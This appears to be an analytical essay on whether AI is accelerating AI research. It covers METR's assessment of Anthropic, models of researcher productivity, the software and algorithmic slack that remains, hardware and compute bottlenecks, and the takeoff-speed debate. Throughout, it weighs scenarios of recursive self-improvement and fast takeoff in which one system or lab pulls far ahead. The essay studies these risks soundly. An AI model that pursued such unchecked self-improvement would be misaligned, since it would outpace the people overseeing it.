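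The best public evidence on a whole laboratory comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR takes no payment for this work, but AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR's researchers had access to Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and records of how much employees used AI, and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers of the public version cannot check much of the reasoning.

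METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that the score of Anthropic's best models has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. At the old rate, the past year's progress would have taken about two years.

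METR's overall estimate is more cautious. It puts the speed-up on well-specified tasks at about two, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's central estimate is well above that forecast, though the low end of its range falls within it.

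The score could be rising faster for reasons other than the use of AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to the use of AI but considers that number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

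Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by helping people, and much less by making contributions of its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement from Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, that METR found AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. AI therefore seems to have made Anthropic's researchers much faster, but it has not automated their research.

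The estimate of 1.9 may be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster on those than on other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. The estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released, and an earlier estimate without them was 1.7. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at released models could still argue that there was one big jump followed by growth at the old rate. The newer data makes that argument harder to believe.

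Even if the estimate is right, it measures only Anthropic's speed. Anthropic's lead also depends on how much its rivals have sped up, and METR did not assess any other company in this way.

### Why twelvefold productivity gives twofold progress

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. According to The Indian Express, that is double what they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, since people answered them with little thought, and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

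METR (2026) had made similar objections in May to a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports. It criticised the sample size and the wording and coarseness of the questions, and pointed to its own earlier research on how badly people judge such effects. But according to KSL, METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the public version of the company's August report understated how much progress had sped up.

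Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how twelvefold productivity and twofold progress could both be roughly true. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full report.

Cotra's argument starts from the two sources of progress in AI capability, more training compute and better methods. If each had contributed one unit of growth a year, the total would be two. To double that total while compute grows as before, methods would have to contribute three units, so they would have to improve three times as fast. If methods had contributed two units and compute one, methods would have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times as fast.

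Better methods, in turn, need both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally:

rate of discovery = √(labour × experiment compute)

If only labour increases, it has to grow fourfold to double the rate of discovery and ninefold to triple it. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra arrives at a speed-up of about tenfold for the researchers, close to what the staff reported.

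She calls this figure very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. Tripling the rate of discovery would take about four times the labour if labour accounted for three quarters of the result, and about eighty times if it accounted for one quarter. The agreement with the staff polls therefore doesn't confirm either number, but the calculation shows that a very large gain for individual researchers is compatible with a modest gain for the laboratory.

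The same effect limited Engelbart's tools, but AI tools now cover much more of the work than his did, and their share is still growing.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Meeting it requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. The company has told investors that it may meet the threshold imminently. Cotra interprets METR's report to mean that the company already has.

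### What the same tools give different users

An ordinary programmer can get much of what the scaffold experiments produced. Zhang and colleagues published the code of the Darwin Gödel Machine, and ELITE cost between 8 and 20 dollars to run on two commercially available models. For that price, a programmer may get an agent that solves noticeably more programming tasks. But the programmer still depends on an AI company's model, and will probably gain more from the company's next release than from rewriting the scaffold again. A programmer who downloads an open-weight model can also retrain it, but has to pay for the compute.

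A frontier laboratory can do all of this too, and use the results to train its next model. It can also use its strongest models before anyone else and run far more tests. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, estimates that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute to run their own models as an outside user has. That is a loose figure from a social media post, but the difference is certainly large. It matters because testing often takes more resources than writing code.

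Programming help and scaffolds are widely available, and almost anyone can now improve scaffolds cheaply. It is much less clear that the speed-up METR found is widely available, since it came from combining the tools with a laboratory's own researchers, unreleased models and compute. A laboratory's lead over others depends on how much of that combination the others also have. An ordinary software firm gets better software from the same public tools, but it does not become a competitor in training frontier models.

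## How much unused efficiency is left in software

The most a strong AI programmer can gain by rewriting code is the slack, meaning the improvement that better software could still get from existing hardware. If rivals with the same chips already run their programs at half the best possible speed, a perfect rewrite would make the AI's programs only twice as fast as theirs. If rivals' programs run at a ten-thousandth of that speed, the rewrite could make the AI's programs 10,000 times as fast. The diffusion argument assumes something close to the first case.

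Programmers can make software more efficient by tuning it, so that the computer does the same calculation faster, or by finding a better method, which gets the same result with less computation. In AI, a better method may be a new network design, a new way of training or better training data. *There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020), which is about how computers can keep getting faster once transistors stop shrinking, similarly treats fitting software to hardware separately from inventing algorithms. The distinction matters here because anyone can calculate the limit of tuning from a chip's peak speed, but nobody knows the limit for better methods.

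### From plain Python to tuned code

Leiserson and colleagues illustrate tuning by multiplying two matrices, or grids of numbers. Neural networks spend most of their computing time on this operation, and a programmer can write it in four lines of Python. Mytton reports in *Paper notes*, a summary of the article, that rewriting those lines in C made them 47 times as fast, and full tuning made them 62,806 times as fast.

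FastCode (2024), an organisation for performance engineering, published timings for each step of a similar exercise, with somewhat different totals.

| Version | Seconds | Gain over previous version | Total gain | Share of chip's peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Python | 21,041.67 | – | 1 | 0.001% |
| 2. Java | 2,387.32 | 8.8 | 9 | 0.007% |
| 3. C | 1,155.77 | 2.1 | 18 | 0.014% |
| 4. Loops in a different order | 177.68 | 6.5 | 118 | 0.09% |
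| 5. Compiler optimisation on | 54.63 | 3.3 | 385 | 0.3% |
| 6. Parallel loops | 3.04 | 18 | 6,921 | 5.4% |
| 7. Parallel divide-and-conquer | 1.30 | 2.3 | 16,197 | 12.6% |
| 8. Vector instructions, by compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 | 30,272 | 23.5% |
| 9. Vector instructions, by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 | 53,292 | 41.7% |
| 10. Intel's own library | 0.41 | 0.97 | 51,497 | 40.1% |

(For version 7 the slides print a gain of 1.38, but the running times give 2.3.)

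The first three versions differ in how the program becomes machine instructions. A Python interpreter works through the program as it runs, Java translates part of it during the run, and a C compiler translates all of it in advance. Version 4 changes only the order of three nested loops, so that the processor reads neighbouring numbers from memory. Version 5 turns on the compiler's optimisations.

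Version 6 spreads the loops over all the processor's cores, and version 7 cuts the matrices into blocks that fit into the fast memory close to each core. The last two versions use vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. The compiler generates them in version 8, and the programmer writes them by hand in version 9.

The running time falls from nearly six hours to under half a second, although every version does the same roughly 137 billion arithmetic operations. Based on FastCode's figures, the chip can do at most about 836 billion operations a second, so no rewrite of this calculation can finish in less than 0.16 seconds. Further rewriting could therefore make version 9 at most 2.4 times faster.

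The last row matters most for the diffusion argument. Intel's engineers tuned that library, and any programmer can call it with a single line of code. An AI that works out version 9 gets code that runs 53,000 times as fast as plain Python, but only slightly faster than the library.

A lot of ordinary software is probably closer to the top of the table than to the bottom because, according to Mytton's notes, programmers have accepted slow code that takes less time to write. AI programming tools greatly reduce the time needed to write fast code, so widely available tools should gradually remove this kind of inefficiency. But a lead in AI depends on the code that trains and runs models, and laboratories already have strong financial reasons to optimize that code.

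### Tuning the code that trains AI

In 2025 Google DeepMind published AlphaEvolve, an AI programming tool that Google had used on this kind of code. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a loop much like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, except that AlphaEvolve rewrites a program that a person gives it, not its own scaffold. The person also supplies instructions and an evaluator, code that scores each new version. AlphaEvolve keeps programs of varied length and complexity so that the search doesn't settle on one design too early.

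*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which freed an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to cut up matrices, the same problem as in version 7 above, for a kernel that Google uses to train its Gemini models. A kernel is a small program that runs directly on AI chips, and this one became 23 percent faster on average.

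Those savings are worth a lot of money to a company of Google's size, but they add almost nothing to a capability lead. Making a kernel 23 percent faster cuts its running time by about 19 percent. If the kernel took a twentieth of the training time, the whole run would finish about 1 percent sooner. The gains were presumably small because Google's engineers had already tuned the code, leaving AlphaEvolve little to improve.

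Models have improved a lot since then, and today's best ones might find more unused efficiency in the same code. But the hardware limits the gain. If a training run already uses 40 percent of its chips' peak speed, even perfect tuning would make it only 2.5 times as fast.

Tools of this type are also no longer confined to Google. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites the open-source tools OpenEvolve and CodeEvolve, as well as several agents that tune code for AI chips. More recently, *Organon* (2026) tests a self-improving agent on 21 tasks, including four kernel problems. It measures kernel speed against the default mode of PyTorch, a common programming library for AI. This comparison is a reasonable test of an agent but a poor measure of how much efficiency a frontier laboratory has left to gain, because a large speed-up over default code may only match what the laboratory's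 engineers have already done. As the AIDE² experiments showed, some apparent kernel gains also disappear in a real training program.

The premise that tuning has little left to gain is probably right for the code that matters most here, which trains frontier models. Plenty of other software is still slow, but this code seems to have room for speedups by small factors rather than thousands. Outsiders can't inspect it, so this is an inference from Google's published results and from the ceiling on speedups.

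### Where better training methods came from

For training methods, researchers can only measure how fast developers have used up slack so far. They usually estimate how much the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates ranging from a factor of 1.1 to 300 a year. Its own best guess is about 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

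The range is so wide partly because companies often don't disclose their training compute, and partly because models reach the top score on a benchmark before anyone can follow a long trend on it. The estimates also miss much of what developers gain after the main training run. Even close agreement between estimates may mean little, because they can measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this is true of three estimates in which the cost halves every six to eight months. Two measure the cost of training, and the third measures the cost of running models, which has fallen mostly because of distillation.

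Rapid past progress shows that there was a lot of unused efficiency, but not that a lot remains. Knowing which changes produced the gains helps in judging how much is left. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Researchers took a small Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and removed one improvement at a time. Most of the improvements individually raised training efficiency by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from LSTMs, an older design, raised it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

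They then checked whether the gains grew with scale. Suppose a developer trains a model with the old method and an amount of compute C. The efficiency gain from the new method is

f(C) = C / (compute that the new method needs for the same performance)

If f is constant, the method helps small and large developers by the same factor, and later refinements to the Transformer behaved roughly this way. The gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers instead grew with scale, from a factor of 7.9 at a low level of performance to 29 at a higher one, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 352 at the compute levels of notable models in 2023. A better split of compute between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give a total gain of about 3,360. The switch to Transformers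 and Chinchilla scaling account for 88 percent of that gain, measured in doublings.

The models in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and the LSTM results are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of compute, so a small error in the measured slope would change the total a lot. The total also doesn't cover all progress, because Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and left out post-training.

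If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, ordinary programmers with good tools would leave some of the best methods undiscovered. A method that helps only at large scale can look mediocre in a small test, or even make the results worse. Thousands of people could try it on small budgets and drop it, leaving the gain to a laboratory that can afford the large test. Even a published method helps more when the developer has more compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of progress gave developers with little compute less than a hundredfold gain, while developers at the frontier gained a factor of thousands.

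Better training data seems easier for competitors to find. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. The newest data made training 12 times as efficient as the 2019 data did, while the newest recipe improved efficiency by a factor of only 3.7. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to them that automated researchers could find many such data improvements just by training on different data and comparing the results. The gains showed up in cheap experiments, so a competitor doesn't need a frontier laboratory's budget to look for them.

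Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models. Most of the collections they tested are also selections from the same web scrape, and filtering can't add data to it. The gains from data and recipe also overlap. Together, the newest data and recipe gained 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years, while multiplying their separate gains of 12 and 3.7 gives 44.

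### How far away the limits might be

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates that once AI can fully automate AI research, training methods could improve by a further 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or a factor of between a million and ten thousand trillion.

Forethought starts its estimate by comparing how efficiently AI and people learn. It assumes that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 arithmetic operations, and that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^24 over a lifetime of learning. On these figures, the AI would learn ten thousand times less efficiently than a person. Both figures are uncertain, so Forethought puts this part of the gap at 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

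Human learning isn't perfectly efficient either. Forethought lists seven ways to improve on it.

| Improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Far more data than one lifetime provides | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Higher-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| No need to obey the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
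| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplied together, the low figures give about 4 orders of magnitude and the high figures about 14. Forethought lowers the upper figure to 10 because it may have counted some gains twice under different names. The final range adds the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude from the comparison with people.

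Forethought admits that much of this is guesswork. The largest entry depends on whether a rule for balancing data against model size in language models also applies to brains, which nobody knows. The biggest historical gain Forethought found was about a hundredfold over three years, far less than the estimate requires. Multiplying separate gains together, as Forethought does, also overpredicted the combined effect in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, where overlap removed about a third of the predicted doublings. If overlap reduced Forethought's whole range by the same proportion, roughly 4 to 11 orders of magnitude would remain. The range could be badly wrong and still leave far more room for improvement than the factor of two or three from tuning.

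But a takeoff can't use all of that slack at once. Improvements get harder to find as developers make the easy ones, and data may take time to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data would slow a takeoff but not stop it. In the 2025 model, which holds compute constant, software alone has about a 60 percent chance of producing more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20 percent chance of producing more than ten. At recent rates, three years of progress is equivalent to a thousandfold increase in training compute. A gain of that size would fall far short of the limits, but a leader that kept it to itself would be very far ahead.

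### Whether weaker AI takes the easy gains first

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will usually build the worse version first. AI that improves AI should therefore also get better in steps, with each system making the improvements it can and leaving the harder ones to its successor.

Suppose three successive systems can find improvements worth 5, 8 and 11 doublings of efficiency. If people have already used the second system to find everything it can, the third adds only 3 doublings, an eightfold gain. Without the earlier systems, it would have added all 11, a gain of about 2,000-fold. The third system is equally capable in both cases, but in the first its rivals already have 8 of the 11 doublings.

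Events so far fit this fairly well. METR found that AI has sped up research at Anthropic without yet automating it. So a mediocre improver has existed without an excellent one for longer than the five days in Yudkowsky's objection.

Forethought also accepts that earlier AI systems might take the easy gains. If the first fully automated AI researcher could speed up software progress thirtyfold, earlier systems might already have sped it up tenfold. In a simulation that includes those earlier systems, software still probably makes more than three years of progress in one year. This may be because software is still far from its limits. If earlier AI had made training a thousand times as efficient, three of the 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of possible gains would be gone and at least three would remain.

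According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

One reply is that ability may have thresholds. Chimpanzee brains are quite similar to human brains, yet chimpanzees have no science or industry. If AI research has such a threshold, a system just below it could work for years without finding what a system just above it finds in a week. In the example, the three systems might reach 5, 6 and 20 doublings, and the second would have left the third with only slightly less to find.

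Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it is unsurprising that these abilities appeared suddenly once they became useful. AI developers do select for usefulness, so they should get useful systems earlier and improve them more steadily. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises this answer but concludes that a very fast takeoff is only slightly more likely as a result. The answer seems right about programming, which developers can measure and train for directly. It is less convincing about judging which research ideas are worth a large experiment, because developers get much less feedback on that.

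A threshold also matters less when each attempt takes little time and compute. A weaker system that finds a good kernel once in a thousand tries can make a thousand tries and test each result to find the good one. That supports Christiano's argument as it applies to tuning. When a training method shows its value only in a run costing millions of dollars, a thousand tries are impractical, and better judgement about what to try matters much more.

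The other reply is that a new idea can make efficiency gains possible where nobody was looking for them. In 2016, researchers could reasonably have thought that LSTMs had little room for improvement, since many variants of the design had brought little benefit. The Transformer appeared a year later, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was already about 77 times as efficient as LSTMs at the compute levels of the time. Years of work on LSTMs had not used up that gain because it came from a different design. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, are a more recent case. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this change improved models about as much as ten times more compute in the main training run would have, though such models cost more to use.

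People found both of these ideas without an AI researcher much better than themselves, and other laboratories soon adopted them, so they are poor examples of one system pulling ahead. But they do show that heavy use of good tools on the current design tells us little about what the next design will offer. The premise that little slack remains is probably false for training methods, where even pessimistic adjustments to Forethought's estimate leave a lot of room for improvement. Christiano's argument gives good reason to think that weaker AI will take many of the easy gains. However, if a laboratory were first to find a design as important as the Transformer, and had the compute to recognise its value, it would start with many possible gains that its rivals' tools had hardly begun to exploit.

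## How far computing hardware limits self-improvement

Even if better training methods could improve AI a thousandfold, a laboratory would still need chips to search for them. Under the hardware premise, nobody can get many more chips quickly, so an excellent AI programmer would have far more ideas than it had the chips to test.

### Where the compute goes

An AI laboratory needs compute to train its main models, run the AI systems that do research, and run experiments. Most experiments are smaller training runs that test an idea before the laboratory tries it in a large one. A chip can serve only one of these purposes at a time.

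Experiments seem to have taken most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that only 10 percent went into final training runs and the other 90 percent into training that never directly shaped a released model. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding work by AI had risen a hundredfold in six months, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public figure for how large that share is.

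Compute for running AI workers is probably not the tightest limit on self-improvement. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If 500,000 tokens equal one researcher's daily work, OpenAI's chips could support the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for error. This assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would need no more computing power than today's systems. Even 2 million is hundreds of times the number of researchers at a frontier laboratory.

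Training and experiments are harder to get around. A frontier training run can take three months or more, and some methods are worth little without a large one, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this dependence, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A laboratory with a fixed number of chips can raise capability through better algorithms only up to a limit, after which further discoveries add nothing. Researchers may also have found methods suited to large scale because their compute kept growing, and they might find other kinds if that growth stopped.

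### Whether each doubling comes faster than the last

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. Each improvement in software lets the laboratory run more AI researchers on those chips, which speeds up the search for further improvements. But the remaining improvements get harder to find. Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the laboratory's cumulative research effort.

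Doubling efficiency once more takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the previous doubling did. Twice as many AI researchers now share that work, so

time for this doubling / time for the last one = 2^(1/r) / 2

At r = 1 the two effects cancel and every doubling takes equally long. At r = 1.5 each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the one before, and at r = 0.7 about 1.35 times as long. The table starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues take as the recent pace for training efficiency.

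| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 20 years |
| 1 | Equally long | 3 years 9 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long | 20 months |

(The formula assumes that twice as many researchers working at once get twice as much done. In reality they duplicate some of each other's work.)

A lot depends on whether r is above or below 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r from the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models, by comparing how fast efficiency improved in each field with how fast the number of published papers grew. The central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models the 90 percent range is 1.07 to 3.21, but in the other two fields it starts well below 1, at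 0.73 and 0.38.

Ho and Whitfill don't put much trust in these numbers. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that language models use, which came from computer vision. They had only an average growth rate for efficiency, so they had to assume steady progress. The underlying model also comes from economics, where inputs grow by a few percent a year. When applied to millions of new AI researchers, it sets no limit on how many can usefully work at once, which implies that an infinite number would finish everything immediately.

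Another measure uses OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Efficiency grew about threefold a year, compute 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. If compute accounts for two thirds of research output, these figures give an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

A more serious problem with using these estimates to predict a takeoff on existing chips is that past research had more compute every year as well as more people. If only the AI workforce grows, and labour accounts for one third of research output, r must be reduced to a third of its estimated value. Every central estimate would then be below 1, at roughly 0.3 to 0.6, although the top of the range for language models would still be 1.07.

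Other errors could mean the true value is higher than estimated. Chan and colleagues note that most estimates leave out post-training and better scaffolds, and that one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. An AI that becomes smarter, not just cheaper to run, might then gain more than the formula allows.

### The time each turn of the loop takes

At r = 1.5, efficiency doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 22 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this result is misleading even as an idealisation. In the equation behind it, every small gain starts to help immediately, but in practice a gain helps only after somebody has built it into the next system.

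Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time from one improved AI to the next. If each generation takes three months, only eight fit into two years, and eight finite improvements add up to a finite total, however large each one is.

He proves that infinite growth in finite time requires capability to keep growing without a ceiling and generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough to have a finite sum. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows past any limit.

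Ord discusses an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers design the chips they run on. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and within four years their speed becomes infinite. But this works only if factories can produce each new generation of chips in half the time the last one took.

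Software improvement loops are faster than hardware ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* notes that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so laboratories might keep shortening them. Ord expects every loop to reach a minimum length. An agent can redesign its scaffold in seconds, but the scaffold is a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, and those gains soon run out unless the model improves too. Better training methods take months to produce gains.

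Once generation time stops shrinking, progress may become exponential, at a much faster rate than before, and later level off. That can still be a very fast takeoff. If each generation takes three months and triples capability, ten generations multiply it by about 59,000 in two and a half years. A minimum generation time therefore prevents capability from growing to infinity in a finite time, but one system could still gain a large lead. The minimum also gives rivals some time to react to each new generation, which they would not have if improvement were continuous.

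### How well thinking can replace experiments

Millions of AI researchers would still have to test their ideas. They could learn more from each test by choosing ideas carefully and running small trials first. But if some questions require a large training run, extra researchers would mostly wait for chips.

Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on experiment compute K and research labour L, research output is

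F = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 1 the formula becomes √(K × L), which Cotra used to explain why very productive researchers speed up a laboratory only modestly.

Suppose compute stays fixed and K, L and F all start at 1. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ falls towards zero as labour grows. Output can therefore never exceed (½)^(1/ρ), which equals 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

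| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, an infinite number of perfect researchers would only double the laboratory's output. The limit rises steeply as the elasticity approaches 1. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a case with ρ = −0.2, or an elasticity of about 0.83, where unlimited labour speeds up software progress roughly 30 times. At 0.9, the limit would be 512 times. So even if compute and labour are complements in the economist's sense, and output has a firm limit, that limit can be high enough to allow decades of progress in a year.

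However, a ceiling on research output does prevent the acceleration from continuing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that with an elasticity below 1, progress on fixed hardware can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They think this is implausible, since human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion. With an elasticity above 1, progress can keep accelerating as long as r exceeds 1.

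### What four laboratories' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity, which is the percentage by which a company's compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. The elasticity should be high if a company can easily use compute in place of people. They estimated it from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 observations from 2014 to 2024 that each covered one company in one year.

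Using raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. When they instead measured compute by the number of near-frontier training runs that a company's research compute could support, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, adding researchers without running more experiments would not increase research output.

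The two results differ because raw compute became much cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. If the price of a calculation halves while the largest training runs become ten times bigger, a frontier experiment costs five times as much. The companies' spending shifted from wages towards compute throughout the period. If the relevant price is that of raw compute, they were replacing labour with something that had become cheaper. But if it is the price of a frontier experiment, they spent a growing share of their money on something whose price had risen faster than wages, so they apparently couldn't do without it.

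The data are too weak to decide between these results. The staff figures include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took the ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This fixes the number of frontier experiments by assumption, and they warn that the estimate based on it could be badly wrong. The ratio differs greatly from Epoch AI's finding that 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute went into something other than final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would distort the result if the true one changed over the years, but not if it was constant.

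History gives some reason to doubt that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and raw compute is very low. Compute per researcher has grown enormously, so if the two were poor substitutes, a shortage of researchers should have held back progress long ago. This is weaker evidence about frontier experiments, whose number has probably grown much more slowly.

The hardware limit depends most on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If a test at a thousandth of frontier size is good enough, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't remove the limit, but AI that kept getting better at predicting large runs from small ones could keep raising it. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales, and think that further research could plausibly improve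 their methods. How well small experiments work probably varies by type of research. Patel and Han found large gains from better data in experiments that used little compute, whereas the main advantage of the Transformer appeared only at larger scales. A hardware limit would then slow the search for new designs much more than the search for better data.

### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

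Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress in AI capability would keep accelerating if a laboratory added no more people or chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it requires that

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The calculation assumes a return to research of 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both grown about threefold a year. It also assumes that each 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each extra point must then raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

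Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain from using Claude Mythos Preview, and the estimate spreads that gain over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, so the gain per point is probably smaller and the shortfall larger. But they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

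The threshold is also uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold a year. If that is right and research inputs have grown threefold a year, the threshold drops to about 7 percent, which is less than the reported gain. But research inputs have probably grown faster than threefold since laboratories began to run so many coding agents, which would raise the threshold again. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

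The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical, and calculates in a 2026 guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a shortfall of that size would mean the 16-point improvement had multiplied research effort by only 1.3 to 1.6.

Naam relies partly on OpenAI's records of its own research work. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help 86 percent of the time. They reached 80 percent success on tasks of about 15 minutes, while benchmarks suggested that models of that generation could manage tasks of about four hours. Naam notes that the two sets of tasks differ, but a sixteenfold gap is hard to dismiss. In Anthropic's records, AI collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of research tasks but completed none entirely by itself.

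Both estimates appeared before METR's November assessment of Anthropic, so neither accounts for its finding that capability there had been rising about twice as fast as before. That finding doesn't refute them, because METR measured progress while Anthropic's staff and compute were both still growing, and a self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without that growth. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which derives a similar threshold, also distinguishes rapid progress from self-sustaining acceleration. Progress can be rapid below the threshold, and a laboratory can cross the threshold before anyone sees an acceleration.

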